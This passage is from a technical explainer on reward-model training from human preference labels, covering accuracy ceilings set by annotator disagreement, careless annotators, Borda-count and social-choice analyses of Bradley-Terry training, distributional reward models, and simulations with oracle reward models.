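A model can also score below the agreement rate, A. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators a second variable that the model lacked. The model scored above A when this variable mattered little and below it when the variable mattered more. The researchers suspect that missing variables and poorly chosen model forms kept many older systems below A. A reward model that misses something people care about, such as whether a cited fact is true, would have the same problem.

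Confusing A with C can waste data. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a test of word similarity whose creators collected new annotations because they believed models had reached the ceiling on older tests. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) simulates true labels and predictions to find the highest score a dataset can support, and warns that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise. This warning is sound for scores above C, but noise isn't needed to explain a score between A and C, because a good model should predict an annotator better than another annotator does.

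### What the ceiling assumes

The derivation assumes that the labels on a pair are independent draws from one population. If annotators confer or can see each other's answers, A rises even though nobody's preferences have changed, and the range for C computed from A is too high.

The training and test labels should also come from the same population. If the test annotators are the teachers of etiquette, for whom p was 0.3, a predictor can be at most 70% accurate on the wedding pair, by choosing the page. A reward model that has learned the general public's preferences would choose the note and match only 30% of the test labels.

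Finally, the predictor receives only the prompt and the two responses. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies the equivalent limit for recognising emotions in text, and defines the label probabilities relative to a population of annotators, a guideline, a context and a set of labels. A model with information from outside the text can exceed the limit without contradicting the mathematics, because its prediction task is easier.

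The prompt can supply some of this information. Suppose the people who label the wedding pair are the users who wrote the prompts. Of 100 users, 80 want the note and 20 want the page. If all 100 type the same words, the ceiling is 0.8. Now suppose 10 of the 20 add that they would like to understand the custom first. For their version of the prompt, p is 0. Among the other 90 users, 80 want the note. A predictor that chooses the page for the 10 and the note for the 90 is right for 10 + 80 users, so the ceiling rises to 0.9. More information can never lower the ceiling, since a predictor does not have to use it.

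This gain depends on whose preferences the labellers apply. Contractors told to judge on the writer's behalf would choose the page after reading the added sentence, but contractors who judge by their own taste would still split 80 to 20, whatever the writer wanted.

### Annotators' accuracy against an oracle

The probability that a random annotator picks the response most of the population prefers is max(p, 1 − p), so C is also the average annotator's accuracy at identifying that response.

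*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives an upper bound on annotators' accuracy against an oracle label that nobody observes. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. If one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The square of the average accuracy is therefore at most the agreement rate, A, so the average accuracy is at most √A.

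When the oracle label is the population's choice, the assumption holds automatically. The pairs on which one annotator matches that choice tend to have larger majorities, so a second annotator is more likely than usual to match it too. The bound is 0.79 for A = 0.63 and 0.85 for A = 0.73. The earlier limits of 0.755 and 0.84 are tighter because Xu and colleagues count only the cases in which both annotators are right, while the earlier formula also includes those in which both are wrong, since two wrong answers must match when there are only two options. The looser bound works for any number of options.

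Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on tasks with known answers, where ten crowdworkers named the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. An average worker was right about colours 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. They then applied the bound to SNLI, a dataset in which five annotators judged how one sentence relates to another. They estimated that an average annotator's accuracy was at most 87.9%, while one language model matched the annotators' combined label 91.9% of the time. They conclude that the model was very probably "superhuman", assuming that where the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

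For preferences, predicting the population's choice better than the average annotator is a modest achievement. A model that has learned only what most people like, and always picks it, does this on every pair with an unequal split. The bound also works in only one direction. If the oracle label records which response is factually correct, low agreement proves that annotators make mistakes, but high agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because two people who always choose the longer response will agree every time, whether or not it is correct.

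### Careless annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose a simple model of carelessness. An annotator judges each pair with care with probability η, the commitment level, and otherwise flips a coin. The chance of a label of 1 is then

ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

Because 40 people answered at random about the wedding pair, η was 0.6, and the labels averaged 0.8 even though p was 1.

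Carelessness multiplies every margin by η. The accuracy ceiling against careless labels falls to (1 + ηE[m])/2, and the agreement rate falls to (1 + η²E[m²])/2, where η is squared because either annotator may be careless. On the three pairs in the table, η = 0.8 lowers the ceiling from 0.72 to 0.67 and the agreement rate from 0.66 to 0.60. The range for C computed from a measured agreement rate needs no further correction, because it applies to the labels as the annotators gave them.

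The best choice on each pair stays the same, since a p above one half remains above one half after shrinking. With enough careless labels, a reward model could still learn to rank responses as careful annotators would, and its accuracy ceiling on a test set with careful labels would again be 0.72. But it would need more training data, because the number of labels needed to detect a majority grows roughly as 1/η², a factor of about 1.6 at η = 0.8.

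Careless labels don't average to p, and so violate marginal unbiasedness, unless the population is evenly split or η is 1. At η = 0.8, a p of 0.95 becomes 0.86, so odds of 19 to 1 become about 6 to 1, and the score difference falls from 2.94 to 1.82, a drop of 38%. A p of 0.7 becomes 0.66, and the score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.66, a drop of 22%. Large differences shrink the most proportionally, and at this η even a unanimous population can't produce a difference above 2.2.

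This uneven shrinking conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose response A truly leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, so that A leads C by 4. At η = 0.8, the labels imply leads of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The first two add up to 2.83 rather than 2.05, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and training can only produce scores that fit them approximately.

If η were known, a developer could correct each observed preference rate by dividing its distance from one half by η. But η is hard to estimate, because agreement of 0.60 could come from careful people who are deeply divided or careless people who mostly share the same preferences. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways to tell these cases apart. In the first, a careful expert labels some of the same pairs. If the expert belongs to the same population, a fall in η from 1 to 0.8 lowers agreement on the three pairs from 66%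 to 63%, a difference that takes many labels to detect. The researchers used calibrated preference models as a stand-in for p and estimated that a reliable check would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of four datasets, because most comparisons were close.

The other method is to show an annotator the same pair twice. If careful annotators always give the same answer, the same fall in η lowers consistency from 100% to 90%, however divided the population is. But careful people also change their minds, so Liu, Wang and colleagues add a parameter δ, the probability that a careful annotator guesses. The consistency rate is then 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, so repeated labels can be used to estimate only the product η(1 − δ). For example, a consistency of 85% fits both η = 0.7 with δ = 0 and η = 0.875 with δ = 0.2.

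All of this assumes that careless answers are random, equally likely to favour either response, and that η is the same for every pair. Annotators may well be more careless with long responses, in which case the margins on those pairs shrink more. Careless answers can do more damage if they consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter of two responses, but one annotator in five always picks the longer one without reading. Only 44% of the labels then favour the shorter response, and a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the longer one.

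### One label, a majority or the probability itself

Many test sets combine several annotators' labels into a majority vote, which raises the highest accuracy a reward model can score. If 70% of the population prefers the same response in a pair, a single label matches that preference with probability 0.70, a majority of three labels with probability 0.78, and a majority of five with probability 0.84. These are also the expected accuracies on such pairs for a model that always picks the response most people prefer, so its measured accuracy rises as the test labels improve, even though the model is the same.

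| Yardstick | p = 0.95 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, one label | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Best accuracy, majority of 3 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Best accuracy, majority of 5 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Lowest log loss | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Inoshita therefore states what each result was measured against, and notes that the majority vote of a few annotators depends partly on chance. When the population is evenly split on a pair, chance decides the majority however many annotators vote. The best possible accuracy is higher still on test sets that keep only pairs with unanimous labels. If three annotators label many pairs of each of our three kinds and the developer discards every pair with a dissenting vote, the best possible accuracy on the rest is 0.90. A reward model could not sustain an accuracy of 0.75 against single labels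 from this population, but the same accuracy would be mediocre on the filtered set.

Accuracy doesn't measure how well a model predicts the size of the majority, but log loss, the cross-entropy loss used in training, does. Its expected value on a pair is the entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), plus a penalty for any error in the predicted probability. The entropy is therefore the lowest possible expected loss, shown in the table's last row. On the pair with p = 0.7, a model that predicts 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.39, more than double the minimum of 0.61. Single labels are enough to compare two models by log loss, since the entropy is the same for both and cancels out, but judging how far one model is from perfect requires knowing the entropy.

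Disagreement among annotators also limits measures of a model's confidence. *RewardUQ* counts how often a reward model is confidently wrong, meaning that its uncertainty ranges for the two responses' scores don't overlap and the label contradicts their order. If p = 0.7 for a pair, a model with exactly the right scores and no uncertainty about them would still be counted as confidently wrong on 30% of that pair's labels.

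Entropy can also be converted into a limit on accuracy through Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest error rate compatible with a given amount of uncertainty. For a single pair with two options, that error rate is exactly min(p, 1 − p). Applied to the average entropy of our three pairs, the inequality gives a minimum error of 0.20, or an accuracy ceiling of 0.80. This is well above the actual ceiling of 0.72 because averaging before converting discards the information about which pairs are clear and which are close.

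### Estimating the ceiling from a few labels

The obvious estimate of C is too high on average when each pair has few labels. It uses the share of votes for response 1 in place of p and averages the larger of the two responses' shares across pairs. With one label per pair, the larger share is always 1, so the estimated ceiling is 100%. On our three pairs, the expected estimate is 0.83 with three labels each and 0.79 with five, while the true value is 0.72. The estimate is too high because chance can make one response look more popular even when people are evenly split. With five votes on such a pair, the response with fewer votes gets 31% of them on average instead of 50%.

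Ishida and colleagues proved that this estimator is biased, and that the bias vanishes as the number of labels per item grows. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, showed that it never underestimates the ceiling on average, and found how fast it improves. With k labels, the bias on one item is at most the smaller of

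p(1 − p) / (k|2p − 1|) and √(π/(2k)).

The first expression shrinks in proportion to 1/k but is infinite at p = 0.5, where only the second, which shrinks more slowly, applies. For an image dataset with about 50 labels per picture and very little disagreement, the new result lowered the upper bound on the bias from 0.557 to 0.003. Preference data benefit less because many pairs have p near 0.5. With 50 labels on an evenly split pair, the estimated error is still 0.44 instead of the true 0.50.

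No formula removes the bias completely for every p. With k votes on a pair, unbiased estimates exist only for polynomials in p of degree k or less, and max(p, 1 − p) is not a polynomial because it has a corner at one half. The agreement rate is a polynomial of degree two, so two labels per pair are enough to estimate it without bias. With many pairs, the range from A to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2 is therefore a safer guide to the ceiling than a single estimate from three or five votes per pair.

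The bias also disappears if we know which response the population prefers on each pair. Ishida and colleagues show that the share of votes against that response is then an unbiased estimate of the Bayes error, even with one label per pair. We usually don't know which response the population prefers. If we use a reward model's choices instead, the same calculation measures the reward model's error rate. Apart from chance variation, the accuracy of any model on fresh labels is therefore a lower bound on C.

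Another approach is to use a model's predicted probabilities as estimates of p, but this can give the wrong ceiling even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the pairs have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions imply a ceiling of 0.5 when the true ceiling is 0.9. Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic calibration, which adjusts probabilities while preserving their order, gives a consistent estimate if the original probabilities rank the items correctly. A reward model would therefore have to rank the pairs correctly by p, which is harder than choosing the right response in each pair.

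The labels used for the estimate must also be collected under the same conditions as the labels used for the test. The people who provided the 50 labels per picture saw shrunken versions, while the original labels were assigned with the help of searches for full-sized images. The extra uncertainty made the estimated Bayes error higher than the error rate of an existing model, which is impossible if both refer to the same task. A similar mismatch would arise if a developer estimated the ceiling from hurried crowdworkers' labels and tested the reward model on experts' labels.

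Inoshita estimated what fraction of a classifier's errors is unavoidable on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about 3.4 emotion labels each, and found that the result depends heavily on the estimator. To keep the estimate from fitting the noise in the test labels, Inoshita used some of each comment's annotators to estimate the unavoidable error and the others to test the classifier. The raw vote shares put the fraction at about 0.52, which would mean that nearly half the errors could be fixed. Two methods that correct for small samples gave between 0.90 and 1.03, which would mean that few or none could be. Inoshita treats a value above 1 as a sign that the unavoidable error was overestimated or that test labels leaked. The only claim that passed all the checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

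Part of the uncertainty comes from carelessness. Inoshita estimates a separate noise rate for each annotator, similar to a personal value of 1 − η, and removes the corresponding share of the disagreement. The average noise rate was 0.26 in a dataset about irony and 0.15 in one about offensive language. Irony had looked more ambiguous before the correction, but afterwards the lowest estimates of unavoidable error were almost equal, at 0.139 and 0.137. The method compares each annotator's answers across many items, so it can't be used on preference datasets that don't record who gave each label.

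## Whether one probability can represent a divided population

A developer who knew p exactly for every pair of responses would know what share of people prefer each response in the pair, but not how much those people care. The developer would still have to turn these shares into one score per response, and when people disagree, there may be no set of scores that fits them.

### What an even split leaves out

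Two populations of 100 people can both have p = 0.5 for the wedding pair. In the first, everyone finds the note and the page equally useful and picks one at random. In the second, 50 people want the note and have no use for the page, and the other 50 want the reverse. In both populations, a binary label from a random person is 1 half the time. More labels from different people don't distinguish the populations, because two strangers agree half the time in both.

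One comparison per annotator can't separate an indifferent population from an evenly split one. Asking each person the same question twice would help, because only people with firm preferences repeat their choice every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys related results for models in which people's values depend on known features of the responses. In these models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal what types of people the population contains. Reward-model training normally discards this information by pooling the labels without regard to who gave them.

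Firm preferences can also differ in strength. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which response 1 is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response 2 is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between the responses, so they produce the same labels, even though response 2 is better on average only in the first. No method that uses only binary labels can choose the response with the higher average value in both populations.

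### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley-Terry model may describe every individual and still fail for the population. Suppose the wedding request has a third answer, a script for a phone call. 80% of people have scores of 2 for the note, 0 for the script and −2 for the page, the other 20% have the reverse, and each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry. Across the population, the note beats the script 73% of the time, and the script beats the page equally often. If one set of scores described everyone, the score differences implied by these percentages would add up and the note would beat the page 88% of the time, but it does so only 79% of the time.

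Because the sigmoid is curved, the average of several people's sigmoids is not a sigmoid, so averaged choices don't follow the formula that each person follows. If everyone shared the majority's scores but 40% of the labels were coin flips, the probabilities would be exactly the same as the divided population's.

With three groups, majority preference can even run in a circle. Take a population divided equally among these rankings:

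| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Note | Script | Page |
| 2 | Script | Page | Note |
| 3 | Page | Note | Script |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the note to the script, groups 1 and 2 prefer the script to the page, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the page to the note, so each majority is two thirds. No single score per response can match all three majorities, because the note would have to score above the script, the script above the page, and the page above the note. The same cycle appears if people choose with some randomness. For example, if each person follows Bradley-Terry with scores of 6, 3 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, each majority is 64%.

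Training on these three pairs would give all the responses the same score, so the reward model would predict 0.5 for every pair. A predictor given p could match a random annotator on two thirds of the labels, but the best possible ranking agrees with the majority on only two of the three pairs, for an accuracy of 56%. A reward model can fall short of the accuracy ceiling even with unlimited data and no errors in interpreting the text, because it gives each response one number. The example shows that such circles are possible but doesn't show that they are common in preference data.

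### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues show what training does when no scores fit, for a broad class of problems they call hidden context. Hidden context is any information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples are the annotator's identity, their passing mood, and the instructions they followed, if a dataset combines labels made under several sets of instructions.

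With unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response, standard preference learning provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure used in voting. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn response. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

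For a single pair, the upward and downward pushes on the scores balance when the prediction q equals p. When a response appears in many pairs but has only one score, the pushes need to balance only in total. At the end of training, every response a satisfies

average over c of σ(r_a − r_c) = average over c of p(a, c),

where c is a randomly drawn competitor and p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side rises whenever r_a rises, and it uses the same competitors' scores for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

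An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the resulting order can differ from both average value and majority preference. The last column gives the scores that Bradley-Terry training would reach with C set to 0.

| Response | Value to people | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
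| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A has more than twice the average value of B, and 60% of people prefer A to B. But 90% prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C, so the fitted model gives B the higher score and predicts that 46% of people prefer A to B. It also predicts that 74% prefer A to C, when 60% do, and that 76% prefer B to C, when 90% do. Cross-entropy training recovers p for each pair only if some set of scores can produce the correct percentages for all pairs at once.

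The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. In this example, B outranks A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses. If the language model generating them produced several paraphrases of A, C's share would fall and A would rank first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but it requires the developer to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

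The Borda count is also each person's percentile rank for a response, averaged over people, so a rise in value from 3 to 10 counts no more than a rise from 3 to 4 if no other response lies in between. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training discourages the chatbot from mentioning it, even though the few who need the grant need it badly. They also warn that the opposite policy would cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. The Borda count and the average value rank responses in the same order if individual departures from the average value are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some responses are more divisive than others.

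A voting rule also gives people reasons to vote tactically. A supporter of A who falsely labels C as better than B lowers B's count and helps A win.

### Axioms for a reward model

Social choice theorists, who study voting mathematically, judge a rule by the conditions, or axioms, that it satisfies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking. In the table above, training fails the second axiom because it puts B first, although majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C.

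When each response has its own free score, training satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda count. But a real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, and Ge and colleagues prove that this can break the guarantee. For scores that are a weighted sum of known features of each response, they construct cases in which a model trained with cross-entropy, or with any of a wide family of other losses, violates both axioms.

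The construction starts with three very different responses on which voters disagree. It then adds a near-copy of each, and every voter slightly prefers the copy of the third response to the original. The weights that best fit the large disagreements happen to give that copy a lower score than the original. Correcting the order would worsen the fit on the other comparisons, which affect the loss far more, so the model ranks the pair against the unanimous preference.

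These are artificial cases, and most reward models train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that other researchers have extended the failure of unanimity to richer models, but that result also shows only that failures can occur. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers move towards that rule when they replace several annotators' labels with the majority vote before training. The rule would put A first in our example, but replacing the labels this way removes the shares needed to estimate p.

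### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average value can be lost by learning from comparisons. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained model's responses, in the worst case over possible populations. Values run from 0 to 1, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. With a larger β, choices follow values more reliably. At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 62% of the time.

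In one hypothetical population with β = 5, 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, and the second chooses it 38% of the time, so every comparison involving A splits almost exactly evenly across the population. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. The labels therefore don't distinguish A from the others, even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. With enough responses to choose from, any method can only guess, and it loses a factor of nearly 2.5 in average value.

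Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. For the Borda count, they prove an upper limit equal to the square of this expression, or 6.4 at β = 5, and show that its distortion must exceed the minimum.

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the loss far larger. Reward model training fits pairs that appear often in the data at the expense of rare ones. If the penalty confines the language model to responses that were rarely compared with each other, it relies on the least accurate part of the reward model. In the worst case, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. The proof uses comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues do not determine how large the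 loss can be when the two match.

### Learning preferences without scores

One reply is to keep p and drop the score. A preference model can take both responses as input and predict p directly, so its predictions don't have to fit a ranking. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on such predictions. It treats choosing responses as a game between two language models, where a model wins when people prefer its response to the other's, and searches for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

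If one response beats every other by majority vote, the solution always gives that response. In the table of A, B and C, it would choose A. In the three-group circle, it gives the note, the script and the page each a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, with or without a limit on how far the language model may move.

However, Nash learning cannot recover information that p lacks. When p = 0.5 for a pair, it treats an indifferent population and a bitterly divided one the same way. Its guarantee, though optimal, still allows a loss of a factor of 2.5 at β = 5.

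### Predicting a mean and a spread

Another reply keeps the scores but makes each one a distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. If values follow normal distributions, and the values of the two responses are independent, then

P(response 1 preferred) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. A second version gives probabilities to a fixed set of values, much like the ordinal probabilistic reward model.

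They tested both versions on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model's training data did not show which criterion each annotator had used. In the mean-and-spread version, the predicted means accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it trained on the mixture. The share was lower for the mixture because the combined labels conflicted.

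Siththaranjan and colleagues then compared safe responses with harmful ones that other language models had given to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The version with fixed values did so 32% of the time when they scored each response by the mean of its distribution, but only 13% when they used a pessimistic estimate near the bottom of the distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from penalizing disputed responses, which would also penalize harmless answers that people disagree about.

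Comparisons alone don't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula leaves the probability unchanged. When p = 0.5, the means are equal and the spread can be anything, so we still can't tell from that pair alone whether people are indifferent or divided. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two "anchors", yes-or-no judgements on whether a single response exceeds a low and a high standard of quality.

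Suppose the low standard is at −1 and the high one at 1. If 84% of people say a response passes the low standard and 16% say it passes the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1, so most people find it middling. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4, so many people find the response either excellent or poor. The two percentages determine the mean and standard deviation, and Fang and colleagues prove that their method recovers both with enough data.

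Their experiments used a weaker kind of anchor. Preference datasets rarely contain such judgements, so the researchers had an existing reward model or a language model score each response, and set the two standards at fixed percentiles of those scores. An anchor label made this way records where one score falls and does not directly measure whether people disagree. The spread the model learns may therefore partly reflect how hard the score is to predict from the text.

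After training on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, a small reward model with anchors was 78% to 82% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 72% for Bradley-Terry and 73% for the mean-and-spread model without anchors. The comparison models didn't receive the extra scores, which may explain some of the gain. But on PPE-P, a test set of human preferences, Bradley-Terry was more accurate (59.3%) than two of the anchored versions (56.3% and 58.2%).

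When trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the anchored versions did better than Bradley-Terry on PPE-P as well, at 61% to 63% against 60.9%. Their cross-entropy was also lower, at 0.73 to 0.78 against 0.86. But predicting 0.5 for every pair would give a cross-entropy of 0.69, so none of these models gave useful estimates of p on that test without further calibration.

### The case for a single default

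A deployed language model often has to answer someone it knows nothing about, so it can't give the note to the people who want it and the page to the rest. The developer can use p to work out how many people each response would suit. With p = 0.8, always giving the note suits 80 people in 100, whatever reasons the other 20 have for preferring the page. If the population is split in half, neither response suits more than half of it, and p = 0.5 represents that correctly. Using p also doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, whereas using average value does.

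The Borda count can be defended in a similar way. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority loves and others reject, which may be what people want from a shared default. Critics usually object that it rewards bland responses.

A developer can also set a default without pooling labels, by estimating each person's preferences and then combining them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study such systems in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If everyone's values are weighted sums of the same features, a developer can find the behaviour with the highest average welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any person or group. The developer needs enough labels from each person to estimate their weights, and must decide how to put different people's values on one scale.

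The argument for one default weakens when the system knows something about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two responses and two equally common types of user, each of which values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed policy has an average value of 0.5, while a policy that can see the user's type achieves 1. They extend Nash learning's guarantee to every group in a chosen list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test using comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single default.

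## Simulations in which the true preference probability is known

Checking a reward model's estimate of p for the wedding pair would mean polling the whole population, and a serious test would need thousands of such polls. In simulations, researchers instead choose p, generate labels from it, train a reward model on those labels and compare its estimates with the p they chose. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of grades or the share of mistakes, which is hard to do with paid annotators.

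### Where a known p comes from

Some simulations contain no text. In one by Fang and colleagues, each prompt and each response was a list of ten random numbers, and fixed neural networks gave every response a true average value and a true spread. Those values determined p for each pair. Ten simulated annotators voted on each pair, and the average of their votes became the training label. Because the researchers had set the true values, they could compare the model's estimates with them directly. But lists of random numbers have no wordiness or factual errors for annotators to judge, so this kind of simulation tests a method's statistics and leaves out the difficulty of reading.

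Other researchers keep real prompts and responses but replace the population with a strong existing reward model. The model scores both responses, and the researchers define p as the sigmoid of the difference between the scores. The results are exact relative to that definition, but they apply to people only as far as the model's probabilities resemble theirs.

### Graded labels from a 27-billion-parameter oracle

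Liu and colleagues used this second approach to test their complexity theorem's prediction that finer unbiased labels leave a reward model less noise to fit. Their pairs came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied p. They trained two much smaller language models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, on four kinds of label: p itself, grades on a five-level scale (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), grades on a three-level scale, and binary labels. They repeated each combination of model and label type five times.

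On RewardBench, Llama's accuracy rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 81.9% with p itself, and Gemma's rose from 82.4% to 87.0%, which removed 22% of Llama's errors and 26% of Gemma's. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, however, accuracy changed by about half a point or less. The four label types also did not always rank in the predicted order, though variation between runs could explain the deviations.

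The theorem concerns new pairs from the same source as the training pairs, where accuracy hardly changed. That result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the predicted probabilities can improve while accuracy stays the same. The theorem doesn't cover RewardBench, whose prompts and responses come from elsewhere, so the gain there needs another explanation. Noisy labels may lead a small model to learn quirks of the training set that do little harm on similar pairs but more on unfamiliar ones.

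All four kinds of label came from the same oracle, so the comparison between them is fair. They differed in how much information about the oracle's preference they gave the learner for each pair. The experiment is therefore also a case of knowledge distillation, and its results support soft labels from a teacher at least as directly as they support graded labels from people.

Liu and colleagues found that mixing a certain share of tied pairs into the training data helped, but unevenly. Training on a tie pulls the pair's two scores together whenever they differ, so part of the benefit may come from restraining overconfident scores, much as a penalty on large score differences would.

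### How the flattening of p affects the comparison

Most of the oracle's raw probabilities were close to 1, which would have left little disagreement to simulate. Liu and colleagues therefore moved them closer to 0.5 by dividing each score difference by a temperature of 20/3 before applying the sigmoid. This changes a raw probability of 0.95 to 0.61, 0.99 to 0.67 and 0.999 to 0.74. After this step, the most common values of p were around 0.6 to 0.7.

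The flattening largely determines how much graded labels can help. The table shows the variance of each label type for a pair whose raw oracle probability is 0.99, assuming the grades follow the two-grade rule.

| Label | Variance at the raw p of 0.99 | Variance at the flattened p of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.010 | 0.222 |
| Three levels | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Five levels | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| p itself | 0 | 0 |

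Without flattening, the binary label has almost no noise, so replacing it with p would remove a variance of only 0.01. With flattening, one binary label in three contradicts the option the oracle rates as more probable, and replacing the label with p would remove over twenty times as much variance.

Two simulated annotators would agree on such a pair only 56% of the time. Human annotators agree about 63% to 73% of the time, so the simulated binary labels are probably noisier than human ones, which probably exaggerates the advantage of finer labels. The mismatch may be even larger for Skywork, because most of its pairs look clear-cut.

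It is hard to tell how clear-cut these pairs really are, because the oracle was trained on them. A raw probability of 0.99 may mean that nearly everyone would prefer the response, or only that the answer was in the oracle's training data. Dividing by a temperature of 20/3 makes the probabilities look more like those of a divided population, but that temperature was not chosen using data from a population. Rescaling also doesn't correct the pairs that people would disagree about but the oracle scores as clear-cut, so these remain easy in the simulation.

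### Simulated annotators who make mistakes

Sun and colleagues also used reward models as annotators, but made their reliability adjustable. When the "golden" reward model's scores for two responses differ by Δ, the simulated annotator picks the higher-scoring one with probability σ(βΔ). At β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and at a large β it is nearly always right. Errors are most common when the scores are close, which seems realistic. Six values of β between 0.5 and 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%.

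The researchers combined these with six language models, two sets of prompts, three ways of choosing responses to compare, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs. They judged each trained reward model by best-of-N selection. A language model generated N = 500 responses to a prompt, the reward model picked one, and the golden model scored the pick.

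The simulations compared Bradley-Terry training with an ordinary classifier that ignores the pairing. The classifier takes each response separately, learns to predict whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. With 40,000 labels, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. As errors became more common, the classifier's performance fell less, and it overtook Bradley-Terry. When β was held at 1 and the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifier did better throughout.

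This result is surprising because the simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their choice probabilities are the sigmoid of a score difference at every β. The classifier's advantage therefore can't come from a poor fit between Bradley-Terry and the labels, and must come from how the two methods behave with a limited number of noisy labels.

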